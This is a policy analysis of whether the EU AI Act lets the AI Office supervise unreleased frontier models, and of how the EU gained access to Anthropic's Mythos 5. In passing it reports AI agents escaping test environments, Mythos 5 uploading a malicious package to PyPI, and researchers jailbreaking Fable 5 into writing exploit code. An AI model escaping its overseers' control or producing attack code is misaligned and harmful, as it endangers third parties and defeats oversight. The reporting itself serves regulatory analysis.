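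Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service. The Act's definition supports him, because putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and a developer that loses control of an agent has not supplied it to anyone.

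Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing, and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". He describes the Act as "product legislation", built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. Such laws mainly regulate the safety of the goods a company sells, and leave most of its internal work to other laws.

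Four members of the European Parliament warned in September of "legislative gaps". They said the current rules do not apply to research, development or testing, which leaves people and companies in Europe exposed to dangerous experiments, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). One of them, Brando Benifei, was a lead negotiator of the Act, so his opinion is useful evidence of what the negotiators intended, but a court would mainly look at the text. The four also had a political reason to stress the gap, because they want the EU to revive its abandoned plan for AI liability rules.

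The exclusion in Article 2 does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test once it reached Hugging Face's servers. This argument is not very convincing, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, and the test reached those servers by accident.

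### Can both readings be partly right?

Both sides rely on recitals, but doing so weakens the Commission's case more. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. The exclusion of testing is in Article 2, while the word "lifecycle" comes from the recitals.

A court could still reconcile the two for any model that eventually reaches the EU market. The Act would not regulate the developer's experiments while they were going on, but on release the developer would have to show that it had assessed the risks throughout development. The Commission could also examine earlier tests, including those that went wrong. But a developer could avoid this scrutiny by never releasing the model in Europe.

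The two readings lead to different results in some situations and to the same result in others:

| Situation | Market reading | Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A model never offered in the EU harms a European company during a test | Not covered | Covered, if the Commission can treat the developer as a provider |
| A developer tests an unreleased successor to a model it sells in the EU | Not covered until release | Covered |
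| Only the developer's own staff use the model | Generally not covered | Covered if the use is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights in the EU |
| A developer releases a model in the United States but withholds it from Europe | Not covered | Generally not covered |

### A model never offered in the EU

Suppose a developer in Texas has never sold anything in Europe. During a hacking test, its model escapes the test environment and shuts down the computers at a factory in Stuttgart.

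This seems to be exactly what Regnier had in mind, but he spoke of enforcing the Act against "any provider", and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. The guidelines don't solve the problem either, because the unfinished models they discuss are ones a company is training "with a view to placing" them on the market, and the Texan developer has no such plan. It also has no representative in the EU, and ordering it to withdraw the model from the EU market would achieve nothing.

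The Commission could try to apply the Act's rules for AI systems, because an agent is an AI system and the Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. But the factory did not use the agent's output in any ordinary sense, and the systemic-risk duties apply only to models.

If the developer sold a different model in Europe, the AI Office could ask how the company protects that model and the computers it runs on, and the answers might also reveal how the company runs its tests. But the escape of an unrelated model would not by itself mean the company had broken Article 55.

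The factory would probably have to rely on other laws, such as those on computer crime. Claiming compensation could also be difficult. Gori notes that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say it did not want a model to escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent the escape.

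### An unreleased successor

Whether the rules cover an unreleased successor depends on whether it comes from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale. If it does, the Commission regards it as "never a new model", in the words of Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

For example, a developer might sell a model in Europe, train the same network in hacking for several more months, and then test the result. Under the guidelines, the model has been on the market all along, so the exclusion for testing before release no longer applies. This is the Commission's strongest case because it holds even if a court accepts the market reading.

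The developer could answer that the guidelines are not binding, and that a version no customer has used is not on the market. But the same rule gives developers until August 2027 to make new versions of their older models comply with the Act. A company that relied on the rule for the later deadline would find it awkward to reject that rule after an accident.

If the successor comes from a new pre-training run, it is a new model, and the exclusion appears to apply until its release. The Commission would know from the notification that the model existed and roughly how much computation it took. It would have to rely on the lifecycle reading to demand more.

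This distinction could matter in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Legal experts quoted by Euronews argue that the Commission lacks the power to investigate because the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. Under the guidelines, however, the Commission could treat the models the agents ran on as already on the market if they were further-trained versions of models already on sale. The AI Office can ask the companies which training runs the models came from.

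### A model that only staff use

Developers use unreleased models for many kinds of work, including research on the next generation of models. Recital 97 exempts a developer's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. The Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to such a product or service or affects people's rights.

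A model that summarises the minutes of staff meetings would be exempt, but one that screens applicants for jobs in Dublin would not. A model that writes training code for the developer's next commercial model is harder to classify. The Commission could call that work essential to the product, while the developer could reply that its engineers would manage without the model, only more slowly.

Pistillo considers two ways to bring internal models under the Act. One is to interpret "placing on the market" so broadly that it includes use in the developer's own business. He doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and it would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

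Pistillo finds the other route more persuasive. A model usually has to be part of a system to be useful to staff, such as a coding agent with access to the company's files. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union", and under recital 97 a developer that builds its model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. This argument works fairly well for a coding agent in OpenAI's Dublin office. It is much weaker if only staff in San Francisco use the agent, and he accepts that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear.

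The AI Act also exempts models and systems that a developer makes and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A lab might claim that all its internal AI research qualifies, but Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research without defining either.

Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while research aimed at developing a product can be much larger. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study it would count as scientific research, while using a model to make commercial training runs more efficient would count as product development.

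He acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Some pure science projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific. Even so, the word "sole" makes it hard to exempt a model that both does research and writes product code.

Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act could then cover a simple internal system but not the company's most capable model. He concedes that lawmakers may have meant to give model developers lighter duties. He concludes that the question remains open, though he leans towards reading the Act as covering most internal use within the EU.

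### A model released only in the United States

The two readings lead to nearly the same result for a model that a developer sells in the United States and withholds from Europe. The developer has no duties under Chapter V if it has clearly excluded Europe from the model's distribution.

Under the Commission's broad definition of a model, a developer could also have duties for a model it refuses to sell in Europe, if that model came from the same pre-training run as one already on sale there. The guidelines do not address this situation, and a court might well find the result excessive.

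When a developer releases a model to only some customers, the AI Office can also be left dependent on the developer's goodwill for access. In spring 2026, Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers, and even with them it would first have had to show that the model was on the EU market.

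### How much of the frontier the Office can see

The public often cannot use a developer's best model. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites a report on February and March 2026 in which the research group METR estimated that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

During those two months, staff may already be using the model and its safeguards may be unfinished. Under the market reading, the AI Office would know that a model was coming but could not demand its safety test results or an incident report until release. If the company kept the model for internal use, the office might never see the results. Under the lifecycle reading, it could ask for this information during training.

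The code of practice closes some of this gap. Its rule against proceeding when risks are unacceptable applies to development as well as release, and model reports must describe any use of the model in developing other models. The code also mentions "near misses", a category missing from the Act, as a reason to reassess risks, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026).

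But the code does not cover Meta, which refused to sign. A signatory can also cooperate without accepting the Commission's view of the law. OpenAI has filed an incident report, for instance, but Hennis points out that under the code a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

Voluntary reporting is most useful if companies report everything important. According to Bot Mutiny, experts on the scientific panel told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may be going unreported and that more capable models tend to drift further from what their designers intended. If they are right, rules that cover only models on the market would leave out the ones most likely to cause trouble.

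### What could settle the question

A court ruling would be authoritative, but it could come only after the Commission made a decision and a company challenged it. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that the Commission's broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes with the companies. The expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could provide a suitable case. They could also end without settling the question, for example if the companies offered commitments or the Commission based its case on models already on sale.

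*New guidance* would be quicker. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines when enforcement or changes in technology require it. It could explain whether a further-trained version counts as released before customers can use it, and when work by staff outside Europe matters under the Act. Developers would then know what to expect, but companies could still dispute the guidance in court, and it cannot extend the Act beyond its text.

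Parliament and the member states could remove the doubt by amending the AI Act. They could, for instance, end the testing exclusion for models with systemic risk, or copy California's SB 53, which expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

The Commission would normally have to propose such an amendment, and it has shown little interest. In September a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Proposing one could weaken the Commission's position against OpenAI and Anthropic, because their lawyers could cite the proposal as evidence that the existing Act does not cover testing.

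## How did the EU get to test Anthropic's Mythos, and who decided?

By 10 September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic first shared a version of Mythos with outsiders. The EU negotiated this access without using the AI Office's legal powers. Anthropic chose who could use the model, but from June the US government could overrule its choices.

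### Why Anthropic limited access

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), the company considered a wide release too risky because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. A hospital's technicians could use such a model to find a hole in their network, but a criminal gang could use it to find the same hole.

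Anthropic therefore gave access only to organisations it invited into a programme called Project Glasswing. About 40 took part at first, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted*. They were supposed to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. By early June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft.

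Security is a good reason to start with these companies. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, its European customers get the repair too. Each extra user also adds a risk, because someone could steal the login details or an insider could misuse the model. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a model it received, its spokesman Regnier promised only that it would take the necessary precautions, The Decoder reported.

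This argument does not explain why Anthropic chose one public body over another. In Europe, only the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, could test Mythos directly. Anthropic may have chosen the institute partly for its experience. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the institute among the outside testers of a later model. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

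### OpenAI's rival offer

OpenAI began offering its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited group on 7 May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Four days later, OpenAI published a letter offering access in Europe from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads its work with governments. The offer covered businesses, governments and EU bodies, including the AI Office, according to Quartz (2026). Regnier said the Commission had not yet decided who would receive the model. He named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as candidates.

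GPT-5.5-Cyber seems to have been a good substitute for Mythos. The UK institute said that GPT-5.5, the general model behind it, "may be the strongest model we have tested", according to the business publication Raconteur. An unnamed source told Axios that the cyber version was "roughly on par with Mythos", eWeek reported. The offer could also help OpenAI win European customers while Anthropic kept them waiting. Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA were already using GPT-5.5.

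The Commission's meetings with Anthropic had still not led to access by then, and Regnier would not say whether the Commission had asked for Mythos. According to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic also declined to attend a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, reportedly because it was invited at short notice.

Political pressure grew during May, when thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission Vice-President Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers started in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

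### Anthropic's offer to ENISA

In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access, according to the Bloomberg report *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026). On 1 June Regnier confirmed "several productive meetings" and welcomed the progress, the broadcaster CNA reported.

Neither side appears to have explained why the offer went to ENISA. The agency's work fits the purpose of Glasswing, which is to defend against hackers. ENISA also does not enforce the AI Act, so Anthropic could let it use Mythos without giving access to the office that might investigate the company.

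The two sides then spent months arguing about the type and scope of access. The details are not public, but they could determine what ENISA is able to learn. If ENISA could only scan its own code with the model, it would learn how useful Mythos is for defence. To find out how much Mythos could help an attacker, ENISA would need a version with few safeguards and permission to let it attack test systems.

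On 9 June, during these talks, Anthropic released two new models built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including sending questions about hacking to an older, less capable model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small number of Glasswing partners. Both models were offline three days later.

### The export-control directive

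On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, including Americans.

The order was an "is informed" letter, with which the department can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

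- section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security
- section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The directive shut out foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including ENISA's staff in Greece and Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. It was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

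The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that much weaker ones could do the same, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

If those results are right, the technique itself added little danger. But the government could reasonably worry that someone who had found one gap would find a larger one, especially as Anthropic admits it probably cannot make any model's safeguards perfect. The company replied that such a strict standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process for doing so.

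### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis for the directive was weak. The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, but Commerce applied it to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A more basic doubt is whether using Mythos remotely counts as an "export" at all. Someone in Athens who sends Mythos a question receives only an answer, while the weights and source code stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not yet have this power.

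The department could answer that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its replies. The Harvard essay finds this unconvincing. Under the same rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but giving them the finished program does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from it. The essay accepts that giving a foreigner the weights probably would be an export, which could matter if the AI Office ever demanded them.

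Mayer Brown finds the security concern more substantial, because the models' reported hacking abilities would interest foreign intelligence services. That is a reason to keep the models from those services, but a poor reason for a licence requirement that also applied to ENISA.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

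### The European reply and the talks at Évian

The Commission responded on Sunday 14 June, saying that such emergency measures should not discriminate against partners, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, which cited Reuters. It was still assessing the effects on users and companies in the EU. It also presented the episode as another reason for Europe to strengthen its "technological sovereignty", or ability to rely on technology it controls.

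The directive treated all foreigners alike, whether a French bank or a Russian one. The Commission was in effect complaining that Europeans had gained nothing from being allies. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset".

G7 leaders met President Trump in the French resort of Évian from 15 to 17 June and discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners" outside the United States could use advanced American models. The talks on it were mainly with Lutnick, around the opening dinner, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. One source said the partners could be either countries or companies. The difference mattered to ENISA because a list of trusted companies would not have helped an EU agency.

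Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued that it was "in our mutual interest" for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely, because Europe and the United States already used each other's technology and had interconnected financial systems (The National, 2026). This was a stronger argument than fairness, since an attack on a European bank could quickly become a problem for American banks.

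President Macron of France, the host, also met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reported that he expected progress within weeks. The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The leaders were still discussing the partner scheme when the summit ended.

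### How Washington eased the restrictions

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The phrase had been used at Évian, but here it meant American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could use the model too, while ENISA could not.

The government lifted the controls on both models four days later, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

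| Date | US decision | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign nationals | None | None |
| 26 June | Exemption for "trusted partners" | None | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | The general public worldwide, from 1 July | US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

Anthropic made security commitments in return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It had trained a new filter that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the US government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. So American officials would be able to test such models before release,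 while the AI Office's right to do so is disputed.

Even after the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still working with the government on access for Glasswing's other partners, both American and foreign. On 17 July the broadcaster CNBC reported that the administration now decided who could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The government reportedly had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme.

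The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. The difference may have been small in practice, because Anthropic had just lost its two best models for 18 days and had a strong reason to treat a request as an order. Wingrove and Metz reported that OpenAI had already agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

### What ENISA received

The EU gained access to OpenAI's models before Anthropic's. It received its first OpenAI model in July, after months of approaches to the company, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. By then OpenAI had newer models than the one it had offered in May. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA received GPT-5.6-Cyber and later GPT-6 Astra. ENISA had Astra within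 about a week of the model's release on 3 September. It is unclear whether the agency ever used GPT-5.5-Cyber.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that Anthropic had given ENISA access to Mythos 5 and that the agency was testing it. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's institute, a close partner of Anthropic's with long experience of testing its models, did not get that version either, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. If so, neither Anthropic nor the US government had singled out the EU.

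The Next Web noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is using. No later change to the agency's access appears to have been announced.

The Next Web described the tests as an early example of the AI Act being applied, citing Article 55, but that article covers only developers' own duties. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

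The AI Office might have had a good case for demanding access to Mythos 5 under Article 92 once its powers began. Fable 5 was on sale worldwide and uses the same underlying model, so Anthropic could not easily have argued that the model was absent from the EU market.

### What the agency does with the models

ENISA's published results come from OpenAI's models. It used one of them to examine the code of an EU project and found four flaws. The most serious, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a free program for tracking security flaws. The program accepted account-recovery links that had already been used, so an attacker could reuse one to reset the password and take over the account. Clubic reported that the developers have since fixed all four flaws.

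ENISA is using the models as a security team would, to protect European software and institutions. This work is useful, but it differs from supervising OpenAI or Anthropic because ENISA can learn a lot about the models' abilities but very little about whether the developers assessed the risks properly. The Commission makes the same distinction in its plan for a European platform where public authorities and companies can test AI for cybersecurity. The platform is meant to improve defence, not to check whether models comply with the AI Act.

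The day before Regnier's announcement, Anthropic published an assessment of four models that had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One was Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. The AI Office is responsible for judging whether Anthropic had managed that risk, but it is not publicly known to have access to Mythos 5.

In November ENISA kept its rating of the cyber threat to the EU at "substantial" and was still evaluating AI's impact before including it, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). The rating is weak evidence about Mythos 5 because it covers the two years to July 2026, before the agency had the model.

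### Who caused the delay?

The US government was only part of the reason for the delay. Anthropic had shared Mythos with its chosen partners for well over a month before offering it to ENISA, and no US order is known to have prevented an earlier offer. The US directive was in force for 18 of the 101 days between the Commission's statement of 1 June and its announcement of 10 September, and most of the delay came after Washington lifted the controls.

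Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic spent those last ten weeks waiting for American permission or still negotiating with the Commission, because neither government has published a decision about ENISA. Bloomberg reported disagreements over the terms, which Anthropic and the Commission could have settled themselves, but it also reported that access for foreign institutions "remained in limbo" after the restrictions eased. If CNBC's sources were right about the partner lists, ENISA probably needed American approval as well.

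It is also uncertain how much the Commission's pressure helped. Anthropic made its offer after weeks of lobbying and granted access about five weeks after the AI Office's powers began. The company may have preferred an agreement with ENISA to a formal demand from its regulator. But OpenAI offered a comparable model in May without any legal threat against it, and Anthropic's access could instead have followed a change of attitude in Washington. The Commission has not said whether the pressure helped.

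### The complaint about dependence

In its action plan of 7 July, the Commission complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether Europeans can use the most advanced models. It accepted that developers may have good safety reasons for limiting access, but objected that they often do not explain who qualifies or how to apply, which can leave hospitals and power companies without tools that could protect them.

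The complaint is partly fair, since Anthropic chose Glasswing's members by invitation. Published criteria would have made it easier for ENISA to show that it qualified, but they would not have helped against the directive, which excluded foreigners however trustworthy they were. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, told Clubic in June that security rules for cloud services can reduce some risks of foreign control but cannot guarantee access if a government blocks the export of a technology. He wanted European alternatives, though not complete self-sufficiency.

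Some officials thought the debate gave Mythos too much importance. At the hearing in May, Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, pointed out that companies were already using less sophisticated models to fix flaws. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, urged people not to forget basic security measures.

Help Net Security's figures support them. Of the IT service providers ENISA surveyed, 45% took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. Attackers can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes minutes. A model that finds flaws faster does little for a hospital whose provider takes that long to patch them, and could add to the backlog.

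The Commission and ENISA planned to publish a "blueprint" for access by the end of 2026. It would set out which European organisations should qualify, what security they need, how developers can admit them, and what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. It would place no new obligations on developers, and Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the wider plan as mostly recommendations. The Commission also wants to explore buying access jointly with member states and to support investment in European models. Joint buying could get Europeans better terms from Anthropic or OpenAI, but the companies would still need to be free to sell.

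## Can the AI Office use what it obtains and keep it secret?

The AI Office has enough people to read developers' documents and question the developers closely, but it relies on contractors for much of its model testing. The AI Act requires it to keep what it obtains secret. The Commission has published little about its security, so it is hard to judge how well the Office could protect something as valuable as a model's weights.

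### How many people supervise the models?

A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026. The AI safety unit had 38 of them and the regulation and compliance unit 34. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds.

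In October the news agency AFP put the whole Office's staff at around 125, in an article carried by The New Indian Express. That number may be old, since the Office's own web page gave "more than 125" in May and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* used the same figure in autumn 2025. It probably doesn't mean that 20 people had left.

The code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies. If it does, a unit of 38 has about three to eight people for each company, and those people also have to write guidance, manage contractors and help revise the code.

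The Commission wants 38 more posts for the Office's new enforcement tasks. AP reported in July that the expansion was already under way, but Soares said the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Some of the new staff would probably supervise AI systems rather than models, since the Digital Omnibus gave the Office more of that work.

Critics say the AI Office needs more staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that its safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them, Transformer reported. Eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The two units had 72 staff in July.

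Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for active enforcement, told Soares that the Office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. SaferAI is also a contractor for the Office, so it has an interest in how the Office spends its money, but the advice is sensible for a unit of this size.

### Why experts are hard to hire

The Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The Office can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime.

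Senior posts stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no permanent head until Matthieu Delescluse's appointment, reported in December 2025 by *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, Delescluse had worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges, and has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. This matters less if his staff have that experience. Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety, came from Google. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 but has since left.

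Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and a year later the Office still had no one in the job. The University of Oxford announced in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* that Abate, one of its professors, had taken the post as enforcement began.

The scientific panel lets the Office consult experts it might never have been able to hire. Its 60 members serve two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They can tell the Office whether a test is well designed, but an advisory panel cannot replace engineers who run tests every day.

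The UK's AI Security Institute has had an easier time hiring. The figures below are the latest that Soares and Transformer give, so the British ones are about a year older:

| | AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Specialists in advanced AI | 38 in the AI safety unit | About 90 technical staff |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at the start |
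| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical jobs |
| Own AI law to enforce | Yes | No |

The totals understate the difference because much of the AI Office promotes the use of AI, while the institute's staff may work entirely on advanced models. The funding figures, from the Centre for Future Generations, are harder to compare because they may not cover the same kinds of spending or number of years.

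The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates, but it still loses people. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp and has worked with both governments, told Axios (*Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, 2026) that British officials had several times resigned suddenly for "a great position at OpenAI". Higher salaries in Brussels would probably help recruitment, but the EU is unlikely to outbid the companies it supervises.

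### What it takes to test a frontier model

Canal says researchers start with a specific threat. For biological weapons, they use historical data to establish what an attacker has to do and what usually goes wrong. They then measure how much a model would help the attacker and judge whether the extra danger amounts to a systemic risk.

Evaluators can measure the help with an *uplift study*. They might give two groups of beginners the same laboratory problem and let only one group use the model. If the group with the model solves the problem far more often, the model has removed an obstacle that used to stop attackers. Such a study needs biologists to recognise a dangerous answer, engineers to get the best performance out of the model, and enough participants to distinguish a real difference from chance. It can easily take longer than the few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

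The AI Office buys much of this work. The European Commission's tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, has six parts. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from a model's effects on people and society. The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents.

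For each of the five risks, contractors help the Office define dangerous scenarios and thresholds, develop tests and monitor new models. They also conduct uplift studies and adversarial tests on demand. The Commission keeps the new tests private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them.

A consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI won the three-year contract on weapons. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, and its subcontractors include EquiStamp, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO. That project runs until the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026).

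The whole tender is worth €9.08 million, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. If the Commission divided the money equally among the six parts over three years, each would get about €500,000 a year. That could pay for a small team and some careful studies, but not for a thorough examination of every new model from every leading developer.

| What a test needs | What the Office has or buys | What it lacks |
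|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | The safety unit, its scientific adviser and contractors | Enough people to test several models at once |
| Good tests | Private tests from contractors, plus existing public ones | A public record of how the tests perform |
| Computing power | Cloud support under the tender | Any publicly known system reserved for running a frontier model's weights |
| Secure rooms | No facility for this purpose that the Commission has described | Evidence that it could safely store weights |
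| Time before release | Early notice of models above the computation threshold | A settled right to test models before release |

The Office's lack of computing power matters only if it runs the weights itself, because a model tested through an API runs on the developer's servers. Timing is a problem in either case, since even a signatory of the code can deliver its model report on the day of release. The Office will therefore often start testing a model after Europeans have begun using it.

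### What the Office must keep secret

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect confidential information. It expressly covers trade secrets and source code. The authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. They must protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it.

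A developer can therefore object if the Office asks for more than it needs. For example, the Office would hardly need the model's training code to check a copyright policy.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU staff to disclose professional secrets, even after their duties have ended. This matters because an official who has read Anthropic's files might later work for OpenAI. However, a former official could still use a competitor's idea from memory without showing anyone a document.

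Members of the scientific panel may see the material, and the European Commission says they have signed declarations of confidentiality. National authorities can also obtain information through the Office, and Article 78 lets the Commission share it with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential. Each additional recipient can be useful, but is also another place the information could leak from.

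### Would the material become a target?

Theft of a model's weights would do the most lasting damage, because the thief could remove the safeguards and the developer could not switch off or repair the stolen copy. But the Office is not publicly known to hold any weights.

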